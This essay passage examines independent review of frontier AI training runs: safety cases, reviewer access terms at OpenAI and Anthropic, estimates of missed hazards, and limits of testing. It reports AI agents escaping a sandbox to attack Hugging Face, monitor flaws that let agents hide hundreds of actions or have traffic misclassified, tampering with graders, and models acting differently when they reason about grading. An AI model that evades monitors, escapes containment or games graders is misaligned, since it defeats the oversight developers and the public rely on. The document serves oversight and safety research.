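The gap is widest in governance, perhaps because companies can copy established practice from other industries. Most frameworks scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. A developer that examines only familiar categories, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, could easily miss an unfamiliar hazard.

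These scores cannot show whether a company does more or less than it promises in its documents. They measure whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and they depend on the scorers' judgement. The criteria are also open to dispute because the researchers based them on the framework by Campos and colleagues, which also came mostly from SaferAI. The invented developer could earn marks for promising "secure sandboxes" while its package server still forwarded requests to outside addresses. A low score might help reviewers decide which questions to ask, but they would have to test the server to discover the forwarding.

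### How the Nimrod safety case became paperwork

A safety case can pass independent scrutiny and still miss a fatal fault. On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in a speech that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes in the lower fuselage, in an area that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

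Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation lawyer, led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). UK regulations had required safety cases for military aircraft since 2002. The defence manufacturer BAE Systems did the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and a Ministry of Defence team did the third. The defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

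Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the inquiry's summary, in which Haddon-Cave considered the safety case the best opportunity to catch serious design flaws that had lain dormant for years. But the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for decades, and the work became a "tick-box" exercise. BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", yet gave the Ministry of Defence's team and QinetiQ the misleading impression at the handover meeting that it had completed the task properly. QinetiQ then supported the work without having read BAE's reports.

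The ministry, as the customer, did little to make up for this. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that neither the ministry nor QinetiQ asked "intelligent questions", and that the officer who signed off the safety case had not checked it carefully. According to a chapter of the inquiry's report hosted by UKMAMS OBA, an association of RAF veterans, reorganisation and savings targets pushed safety down the ministry's agenda. BAE responded to the inquiry by saying that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. But uncertainty about the cause would not excuse the unfinished hazard analysis.

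The Nimrod had an independent adviser but received very little independent examination, so the case is poor evidence that careful outside review fails. It does show that an organisation can appoint a reviewer and get a signature without anyone checking the hazards. A reviewer could have found the problem in an afternoon by opening BAE's reports and counting the unresolved entries. For the invented training run, the developer could state the number of open hazards on the first page of its analysis, and the panel would list in its letter the documents its members had read.

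The same problem occurs outside aviation and safety cases. The London Review of Books article compares the Nimrod case with that of a butcher whose shop caused an outbreak of illness. The butcher had a written hazard analysis, as food businesses do, but it made physically impossible claims about how fast meat would cool and left out the bought-in products whose mishandling caused the outbreak. Environmental health officers inspected the shop but missed these faults. A hazard analysis can therefore also become mere paperwork if inspectors check that it exists but do not compare it with the work it describes.

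Haddon-Cave wanted to reform safety cases rather than abolish them. He proposed shorter "Risk Cases", which Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* summarises as succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". "Home-grown" means that the people who run the system should write the document instead of buying it from consultants. In a statement that December, Haddon-Cave noted that the ministry had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases and an independent airworthiness authority.

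### Should reviewers try to show that a system is unsafe?

Nancy Leveson, the engineer behind STPA, raises a broader concern that people who write a safety case to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence for that conclusion and explain away the rest. She proposes that reviewers instead try to show that the system is unsafe. The belief that the Nimrod aircraft was safe anyway had much the same effect as the bias she describes, and neither a large budget nor an independent adviser corrected it.

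Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues accept her point about bias but still see value in safety cases. They reviewed DeepMind's case with the aim she recommends, and their method requires reviewers to search for defeaters. They think an explicit argument gives critics specific claims to challenge. The CrowdStrike example is effective only because DeepMind had stated its premise about human oversight. But they accept that a safety case does not by itself ensure that decision-makers understand the risks, and they want reviewers to look for evidence of that understanding.

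Searching for faults can also bias a review. A determined critic will find something wrong with almost any long document, and a panel that measured its success by the number of findings would have a reason to record trivial ones. Grading findings and giving the developer a right of reply would limit this. Neither Leveson's approach nor the defence of safety cases has strong data behind it, and one successful critique of a published argument does not show that adversarial review prevents accidents.

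A preliminary hazard analysis should be less prone to this bias, because its writers begin by asking how the system could cause harm. But they usually work for the company that wants to start training, and they may stop looking once the list seems long enough. The panel's own list of hazards would help expose this.

### Advice about models not yet trained

The closest thing to an exception is a short set of recommendations in METR's 2025 review, some of which concern future models. METR originally advised Anthropic to avoid unnecessary training pressure on its models' reasoning, and noted that the company had since suggested steps in this direction. It also suggested that Anthropic explore filtering discussions of scheming (covert plotting against a model's developers) from pretraining data. It recommended that Anthropic make more predictions about a model's performance, so that unexpected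 results would stand out.

These were suggestions at the end of a review of finished models, not findings about a training plan. METR also investigated OpenAI's agents, but only after they had attacked Hugging Face. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues leave the question of involving reviewers earlier in development to future work. The outside assessors OpenAI has brought in to look at training may eventually provide more direct evidence, if the company lets them publish their findings.

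METR's question about the chain of thought gives some idea of what an early reviewer might catch. Anthropic discovered the possible pressure only after it had trained and released the models, when it could correct the report but not the training. In the invented run, a reviewer could ask the same question before week one, while an engineer could still change what the grader sees.

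## What access would reviewers need?

Outside evaluators usually ask a developer for the model, but the model that a reinforcement-learning run will produce does not exist before the run. OpenAI wrote in a 2025 account of its external testing that it had supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4, but even an early checkpoint exists only after training has begun. A panel reviewing the invented run would therefore have to examine what the developer has before week one.

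### What exists before the run

Four weeks before the start, the developer has a finished base model and perhaps checkpoints of earlier agents. Engineers have written most of the training tasks, the graders and the monitor, and are still building the sandbox. Staff have forecast the agent's capabilities and have records of past incidents. Reviewers can use each kind of material to test a different claim in the hazard analysis.

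| What reviewers would see | Claim in the analysis (invented run) | How they could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and earlier agents' checkpoints | The agent will start without a habit of tampering | Give the base model 50 of the planned tasks and read what it tries |
| Training tasks and graders | Honest work always scores higher than tampering | Look for tasks that nobody could pass honestly |
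| Sandbox | Agents cannot reach outside computers | Give a network specialist the agent's permissions and let him try to get out |
| Monitoring system | The monitor records everything the agents do | Change each setting an agent could change, then check the record |
| Source code | The stop command works even if the scheduler has crashed | Trace the command through the code, then crash the scheduler |
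| Capability forecasts | The agent will not outgrow the sandbox before week four | Compare forecasts for earlier runs with the results |
| Incident records | No agent has ever left this sandbox | Read the original logs as well as the summary |
| Staff | The engineer on call can stop the run alone | Ask her in private, then watch a drill |

In several of these tests, a person can stand in for the missing agent. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes a pilot at Anthropic in March 2026, in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. Changing a single setting in an agent's computing environment made the system misclassify the agent's traffic, which made Anthropic much less likely to monitor it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's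 infrastructure. A copy of the monitor rebuilt for outsiders might not have contained the flaw. The test didn't depend on a more capable model, so a panel could look for similar faults before week one.

METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, did a similar exercise at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two groups found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The access agreement should therefore allow a panel to return to the sandbox and check the developer's repairs.

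Tests on earlier models are weaker evidence. Reviewers who find that the base model can't leave the sandbox still know little about what the agent could do after six weeks of training with tools. They would learn more from a short trial in which the developer trained the base model on a sample of the planned tasks and let the panel examine the result. The trial might expose a grader that rewards tampering from the start, but probably not a habit that takes weeks to develop.

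Incident records are useful only if reviewers can examine the evidence behind the summary. Researchers from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators also had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. If training tasks contributed to an earlier escape and the invented developer planned to reuse them, a reviewer with only the incident summary would have no way to notice.

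### The four levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Reviewers with less access can still reach conclusions, but weaker ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves. In the paper, "audit" covers both checking a company's safety and security claims and judging its systems and practices against relevant standards.

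| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Yes, the peak of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer company statements | Company-level risks, assessed more as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
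| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted | Risks across the company's systems and processes | No |
| AAL-4 | The fewest assumptions | The same, and that the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | No |

If the invented developer sent the panel a network diagram and a copy of the sandbox, the panel could conclude that this copy blocks requests to outside computers, which is roughly a first-level conclusion. If the panel inspected the live cluster and questioned the engineers who maintain it, it could conclude that the agents' actual sandbox blocks those requests and that staff follow a sound procedure for changing the list of approved addresses. That would be closer to a second-level conclusion, though for one project rather than the whole company. In either case, the panel could not rule out a second cluster that nobody had mentioned, so its letter should state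 which facts the panel took on trust from the developer.

Brundage and colleagues want the depth of access to be proportional to the assurance an audit is meant to give. For the most sensitive material, a few members of the audit team could read it on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or an AI system could summarise documents that nobody outside the company may see. Summaries would need care in a hazard review, since one could leave out the one line about the package server. More than 40 people wrote the paper, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which could gain work if companies adopted its recommendations. That is a reason to check the paper's argument for access against what outsiders have found when given access, and the flaws they found in the two monitoring systems support it.

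### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with four organisations whose staff would work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. Each assessor's access depends on its task.

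Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, will send six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four areas of study, and OpenAI states them as claims for Apollo to test:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their safeguards.
- Strong evaluations and attempts at provocation do not bring out such behaviour.
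- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo will see relevant code, datasets and the results of reinforcement-learning runs, including the available reasoning and rewards. It can also query intermediate checkpoints. Its access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo plans two public reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims.

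METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date for misaligned behaviour, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. The terms Mowshowitz quotes let METR sample checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records, and set its own priorities within that run. A second, broader assessment would cover OpenAI's monitors but still depends on an agreement about its scope.

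Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December studying the tests that OpenAI uses after training to detect deception, manipulation and attempts to exploit graders. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and read the models' raw chains of thought, selected evaluations, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and safety case documents. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. It pays for computing power, but Transluce accepts no fee. The two organisations intend to carry out a second assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks and with broader access.

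Goodfire develops interpretability tools, which analyse a model's internal calculations. Its researchers will help monitor and debug training runs. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. It may still be valuable for safety, but a reader who wants an independent verdict on OpenAI would have to look to the other three.

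Apollo can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, although it may suggest names. It cannot publish what it learns in a conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The restriction on publishing has a reasonable purpose, because employees can be mistaken and a casual remark could become a headline. In the invented run, a timed night drill could confirm the on-call engineer's remark that she would phone the research lead first. Reviewers would have more trouble confirming that a manager had told her in March to stop raising the subject.

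OpenAI can also ask assessors to redact confidential information from their reports. Transluce has editorial control of its report and can disclose whether redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions, but it cannot publish any results about internal-only models. The Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the complete version. If a hazard review were also barred from publishing results about internal-only models, the panel could publish almost none of its findings, because every checkpoint of the invented agent is internal until release.

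None of the four tasks involves reviewing a training plan before the run starts. Apollo's study of training incentives comes closest because it examines the data and rewards that shaped a model, but it covers training that has already taken place. Its findings could still help a panel reviewing OpenAI's next run if the company planned to reuse the same tasks or graders.

### Altman's pledge, METR's proposals and Anthropic's programme

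On 12 September, after Amodei had promised to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic, Altman pledged that OpenAI would give outside evaluators "employee-like access". The phrase is ambiguous because employees' access varies by role. Charnock and colleagues usefully suggest defining it as the access given to employees who do similar risk assessments or to senior alignment researchers. The November terms fall short of that standard. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI linked the pilots to its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement among AI companies, without mentioning Altman's pledge.

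METR had asked for more in October. Mother Jones quotes it as saying that experiments on unreleased models would ideally include access to code, including training code, and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR also proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR was narrower than the broad assessment of misalignment METR had outlined.

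Anthropic's programme, announced on 15 October, is closer to what METR asked for. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks.

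| | OpenAI's pilots | METR at Anthropic | METR's October proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Agreed models, records and periods | Roughly what internal risk assessment teams can see | Code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's |
| Staff | For Apollo, employees OpenAI has authorised | Company encourages staff to share information | Private interviews |
| Publication | Transluce controls its report, but cannot cover internal-only models | Anthropic has no veto | Timely publication |
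| Redactions | Assessors can explain their effect on the conclusions | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute in public | Openness about what the company removed |

METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing for evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The middle tier gives evaluators more information and lets them publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. A review body for hazard analyses would need at least the middle tier's publication rights, because if the panel's letter needed the developer's approval, the developer could delay it until after the run had started.

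Even the highest tier of access may not include model architecture, which matters for early review because pretraining fixes it. Reuters reports that architecture, customer data and legally privileged information all remain off limits to METR, while UA.News lists the same three as categories that Anthropic may remove from reports. If METR cannot see the architecture at all, a panel with the same access could review the invented reinforcement-learning run fairly well, but it could not review architecture, the most important decision before pretraining.

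Publication terms for reviewers have become more generous during 2026. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's (2026) report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies approved which non-public facts could appear in the public one. After the summer exercise on OpenAI's monitors, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report, but they had agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. By November, Apollo and Transluce had the right to explain how redactions affected their conclusions. But the companies loosened the terms partly under pressure. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as negotiations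 went on.

### The critics and the dismissed researchers

Critics of OpenAI's pilots object most strongly to the limits on talking to staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to speak to employees. She said that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. If an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. No assessor can read Slack, the employees' internal messaging service.

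That objection is especially strong for a hazard analysis. An engineer may know about a way out of the sandbox that was never added to the written list, and a message from three months ago may show that the team discussed it and moved on. In the invented project, reviewers could find this by asking only for the messages of the teams that built the sandbox and the grader, which would expose far less than general access to Slack.

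*Mother Jones* objects that OpenAI can approve assessors' staff, decide whom they speak to and offer each organisation different terms. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and considers the four assessors good choices, but points out that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge and argue that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to hide. According to Mowshowitz, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI's ostensible reason for dismissing them was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls seeing outside auditors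 negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI. He asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", since Altman had already promised the access, and says nobody had a good answer. Tomek Korbak, who was the technical contact for the outside investigators, thinks the programme treats auditors as contractors hired for particular tasks, according to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which largely rewrites NPR's report.

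The three know how OpenAI deals with outside investigators, but they are also in dispute with a former employer. Their account does not establish whether the dismissals were justified. The dismissals may deter other employees either way, as Mowshowitz suggests when he warns of an additional chilling effect. An engineer who has seen colleagues lose their jobs over contact with outside reviewers may decide to say as little as possible to the next ones. A review body could reduce this risk by agreeing with the developer in advance on subjects that any employee may discuss, such as the sandbox, the graders and the stop command, so that engineers know before an interview that they have permission to answer.

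### How the companies defend the limits

OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships and help establish good practice. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved group and seek official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

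The point about standards is partly fair. Brundage and colleagues also say that standards for working with outside assessors are at an early stage, and Charnock and colleagues wrote their paper largely to fill that gap. But the AI Evaluator Forum has published minimum conditions for independent AI evaluation, and Transluce will use them to document its terms. Anthropic gave METR broader access a month earlier without waiting for an agreed standard. The lack of a standard may explain why OpenAI started with pilots, but it hardly explains why nobody is allowed to read the messages about a particular safeguard.

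Security and confidentiality are stronger reasons to limit access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of training and computing power are commercially sensitive. People who work inside a company also learn things by accident, from overheard conversations or whiteboard diagrams. Charnock and colleagues reply that an evaluator under strict restrictions could pose less risk to trade secrets than an ordinary employee, who may be free to join a competitor. That seems right for a single evaluator, but a standing body would send the same reviewers to several rival developers, so each company would have reason to worry about what its competitors could learn from them.

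Developers also have a legal worry. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A written finding that the invented sandbox has an open route could become evidence against the developer if an agent later used that route. While reviews remain voluntary, a developer can avoid this risk by refusing one. A developer might also write a vaguer hazard analysis because of this worry, which would make the review less useful.

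### Protecting secrets without weakening the review

Other industries let outsiders examine confidential material under controlled conditions, and most of the arrangements would suit an AI developer. In US patent cases, experts read an opponent's source code on a secured computer, take no copies away and have every inspection logged. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable offices at the bank, with read-only access to its systems. The reviewers of the invented run could likewise use the developer's computers in a locked room, and keep their notes there until both sides had agreed what could leave. They would need more than read-only access for some tests, such as checking that a stop command works. They could run those tests on the sandbox before any agent was working in it.

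The developer could also vet the people who enter the room. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised, and an AI review body could require its reviewers to wait a similar period before accepting paid work from any developer they have visited. Vetting should cover only security and conflicts of interest. If the developer could reject a reviewer without giving a reason, it could keep out the network specialist most likely to find the open route. The body could prevent this by keeping a list of cleared reviewers and choosing the panel from it.

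Logging every query reviewers make helps a developer detect misuse, but the log also shows what the reviewers suspect. If a reviewer interviewed an engineer privately and then searched the incident records for a particular night, the training team could guess from the log what the engineer had said. To prevent this, the developer's security staff could hold the log and show it to the training team's managers only if the security staff suspected a breach. This would also protect employees who spoke to the panel.

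The confidential annex to the panel's letter could go to the developer's board. The public letter should state whether the annex changes the panel's conclusions, as Charnock and colleagues recommend for redactions. A narrow right to redact is reasonable. Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before evaluators publish their findings. Such a clause would defeat the purpose of a hazard review, because the developers with the worst findings would have the most reason to use it.

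Charnock and colleagues propose that a developer should grant any request for information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and should tell the evaluators the reason. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. A panel's letter on the invented run could include a similar record.

| Request (invented) | Developer's answer | Effect on the panel's conclusions |
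|---|---|---|
| Live test of the package server | Granted | The panel tested the route itself and relies on no statement from the developer |
| Sandbox team's messages from the past three months | Granted, on site only | The panel found no discussion of a hazard missing from the list, but could not see private calls |
| Full training data of the base model | Refused as a trade secret, summary supplied | The panel cannot say whether the data encourages tampering |
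| Private interview with the research lead | Refused, company lawyer present | The panel gives little weight to the lead's account of past stops |

Such a record reveals no secrets, and it would make repeated refusals visible across runs. It works only if the panel can publish it without the developer's consent. The two sides would have to settle these terms before the first review, since a 20-day timetable leaves no time to negotiate. A standing body could sign one agreement with each developer and use it for every later run. That agreement would also let reviewers return at short notice if an engineer rewrote the grader on day 15.

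## How can a review deal with hazards nobody has listed?

Even if the invented developer granted every request for access, the panel could approve a hazard analysis that leaves out whatever goes wrong in week six. Reviewers' options depend on why a hazard is missing.

### Omissions, combinations and new behaviour

A hazard missing from the analysis may already be well known in another field. Security engineers know that isolated programs can pass messages through a service they share, but the training specialists who write the invented analysis might not. Checklists, records of past incidents, a specialist from the right field and the panel's practice of writing its own list first can all catch such an omission.

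A hazard can also come from a combination of parts that the analysis describes correctly. The invented developer might record a few unsolvable training tasks as wasted computing time and the package server as a network risk, without considering that an agent stuck on one of those tasks may spend days exploring the server. Nobody can check every combination, since 20 items form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. STPA narrows the search by tracing commands and information through the system. Reviewers could also start with anything that many agents share, and ask who can write to it and who can read what is written. Testers who attack the whole system will find some combinations that neither approach reveals.

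The hardest hazards to deal with are kinds of behaviour that no earlier system has shown. Analysts can guess at them but can't easily tell which guesses deserve attention. Short trials, close observation and safeguards that work whatever the agent does are more useful than another day spent listing hazards. Once an engineer has seen a new behaviour, though, leaving it out of the next analysis is an ordinary omission.

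### Estimating how many hazards two teams missed

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Reviewers can apply the same method, called capture-recapture, to lists of hazards.

Suppose two teams study the invented run without consulting each other. One lists 20 hazards, the other lists 16, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team therefore found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all the hazards that exist, its 16 are half of the total:

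estimated total = (20 × 16) ÷ 10 = 32

Together the lists contain 20 + 16 − 10 = 26 different hazards, which leaves an estimated 6 that neither team found. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. Its standard error is about 4, so even if every assumption holds, the teams could plausibly have missed anywhere from none to about a dozen.

The main assumption is that a hazard found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second team. But teams with similar training tend to notice and overlook the same hazards. If this led the two lists to share 14 hazards instead of 10, the estimated total would fall to about 23. The teams would have listed 22 of those, so the analysis would look almost complete.

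The error can be large even when the teams never talk to each other. Suppose there are 40 hazards, 20 obvious and 20 obscure, and each team has a 90% chance of finding each obvious hazard and a 10% chance of finding each obscure one. On average, each team lists 20 hazards, and about 16.4 appear on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 24, which suggests that the teams have missed at most one hazard, when they have actually missed about 16.

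Hazards that neither team could have found don't affect the calculation. The lists and their overlap would be the same whether there were none of these hazards or a hundred, so the method cannot count new kinds of behaviour.

Software engineers have tried the method on design documents, as in *Estimating Software Fault Content Before Coding* (Eick, Loader and colleagues, 1992). *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 2000) compared several versions using data from real inspections. With too few inspectors, none was accurate enough and they could substantially underestimate the number of defects, which is a concern for a review with only two teams.

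The estimate will be too high if one team specialises in networks and the other in training, because they will list few of the same hazards. It also depends on whether somebody decides that "the agent reaches the internet" and "the package server forwards requests" are one hazard or two. The panel should therefore treat the result as a rough minimum. An estimate of six missing hazards would be a good reason to bring in a specialist with a different background, but the panel shouldn't stop looking just because the estimate is zero.

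### What a clean test record supports

Tests can reveal a hazard that nobody has named, since an agent may do something unexpected during one. But a long run of tests without failures does not show that no serious hazard is left.

If the invented agent has a chance p of escaping its sandbox in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no escapes in 1,000 trials is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Statisticians usually set the upper limit on p at the value that makes this chance 1 in 20, which here is about 0.003, or 0.3%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer, a shortcut called the rule of three. An escape rate of 0.3% would mean about 3,000 escapes in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,000 trials without an escape are too few to show that.

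Even this weak conclusion holds only if the trials are independent. If agents can share what they discover, one agent's success could spread to the rest of its batch. At worst, 1,000 agents running in 20 batches amount to 20 trials, and the upper bound rises to about 14%.

The trials must also resemble later use. OpenAI accepts in *How we measure alignment* that it cannot test a model in every environment, and that its fixed sets of tests mostly cover failures it already knows about. It also found that models which often reason about how they are being graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The models behaved better in real use in this case, but the difference means that a failure rate measured in testing may not hold in later use.

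Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a more general argument about the limits of testing in *Validation of ultrahigh dependability for software-based systems* (1993). Suppose an assessor starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for t hours without failing. Under a standard way of representing that initial ignorance, the probability that it will survive another s hours is

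t ÷ (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and only about a 0.1% chance of running another million. To support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, aviation's figure for catastrophic failures, testers would need to observe the system for roughly a billion hours, or over 100,000 years.

Other evidence, such as a good record with similar programs, can improve on initial ignorance, but Littlewood and Strigini did not think it could close a gap of that size. A program might be that reliable without anybody being able to demonstrate it. Running copies in parallel does not solve the problem. In eight weeks, 1,000 hypothetical agents would accumulate about 1.3 million agent-hours, which is less than one seven-hundredth of a billion hours, and the copies would share the same faults.

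### Safeguards that work on unnamed hazards

If reviewers cannot complete the list of hazards or prove it complete, they can at least ask which safeguards would still work against an unlisted one. Containment is the most obvious example, because a sandbox with no route to the internet holds both an agent that is trying to cheat and one that has followed a bad link by mistake. However, the sandbox may have faults. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, points out that people who design sandboxes for web browsers assume that somebody will eventually break them, so they add further barriers and monitoring to limit the damage.

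Margins protect against forecasts that are too low. If the invented developer expects its agent to solve 10% of escape exercises by week four, it could build the sandbox to hold a tester who solves 40%. No theory gives the right margin for AI, so the developer would have to use its judgement, but the panel could at least see the number and argue about it.

The developer can also add agents in stages. Ten agents form 45 possible pairs, while 1,000 form 499,500, so a hazard that depends on agents finding one another might appear only in a large run. A week without problems among ten agents is therefore weak evidence that 1,000 would be safe. Staging is still useful if somebody examines the results before each increase, because fewer agents are running when staff first notice a problem.

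Observers need a way to notice behaviour that they aren't looking for. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which lightweight detectors select what more resource-intensive reviewers examine. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI also sends the reviewers a random 5% of the traffic that the detectors did not flag, because it doesn't yet know whether the detectors catch unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. A sample of that size has a 99% chance of including at least one example of a behaviour that occurs in 100 unflagged records, but only about a 40% chance if the behaviour occurs in ten, and the reviewer must still recognise it as a problem.

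OpenAI also treats a drop in a user's mood as a general warning sign for ChatGPT. AI judges look for conversations where this happens, then check whether something the model did might have caused it. The invented agent has no users during training, but its engineers could watch for comparable signs, such as unexplained network traffic or a task that takes ten times longer than usual.

Monitoring can have gaps too. Diario TI reports an example from METR and Redwood Research's summer exercise at OpenAI. Between May and July, about 10% of the traffic OpenAI meant to monitor from its coding agent, Codex, may have gone unreviewed. A panel should ask how much of the run each monitor actually covers.

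### Forecasts recorded before the run

After seeing a strange result, engineers can easily persuade themselves that they half expected it. If the developer writes down its expectations before week one, it and the panel can later see which results were surprising, even if nobody can yet explain them. METR's advice to Anthropic to make more predictions about its models' performance had the same purpose.

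The invented developer might record ten forecasts, including the agent's success rate on escape exercises, the average length of a task, and the share of tasks in which an agent mentions other agents. Each forecast would be a range that the developer is 90% confident will contain the result. Even if the ranges are accurate and independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one will miss, a 26% chance that two or more will, and a 7% chance that three or more will. Three misses would therefore be a sensible threshold for re-examining the analysis. A single enormous miss should also prompt a re-examination, even if the other nine forecasts are right.

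A developer could make its forecast ranges so wide that no result would fall outside them. Reviewers could check for this by comparing the ranges with results from earlier runs. Forecasts also cover only quantities that someone has chosen to measure, so they work best alongside random sampling.

### The Energy Department's rule for reopening an analysis

A surprise has little effect on safety if the run continues while people discuss it. The US Department of Energy, whose contractors operate nuclear laboratories and waste facilities, has a procedure for this situation in its nuclear safety rule, 10 CFR Part 830. A contractor that discovers a potential inadequacy in a facility's approved safety analysis must:

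- put the facility in a safe condition, or keep it in one, while it evaluates the situation
- notify the department
- determine whether the problem is an "unreviewed safety question", and promptly report the result
- submit its safety evaluation before it lifts any restriction it has imposed.

An unreviewed safety question can be the possibility of a type of accident that the analysis never considered, or a sign that the analysis is inadequate in some other way. The department's guidance lists typical causes, including equipment that doesn't match the documents, an incident during operation, and new information such as an error in a calculation.

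The word "potential" matters most for AI because the contractor has to act before anyone has proved the analysis wrong. The contractor must then show that lifting the restrictions is safe. In an ordinary company meeting, an engineer with a vague worry usually has to prove a problem exists before anyone stops an expensive project.

A review body could adopt the procedure by agreeing with the developer, before a run, on which events or measurements will send a completed review back to the panel. Each of these reopening triggers should come with an immediate restriction.

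| Reopening trigger (invented example) | Immediate restriction |
|---|---|
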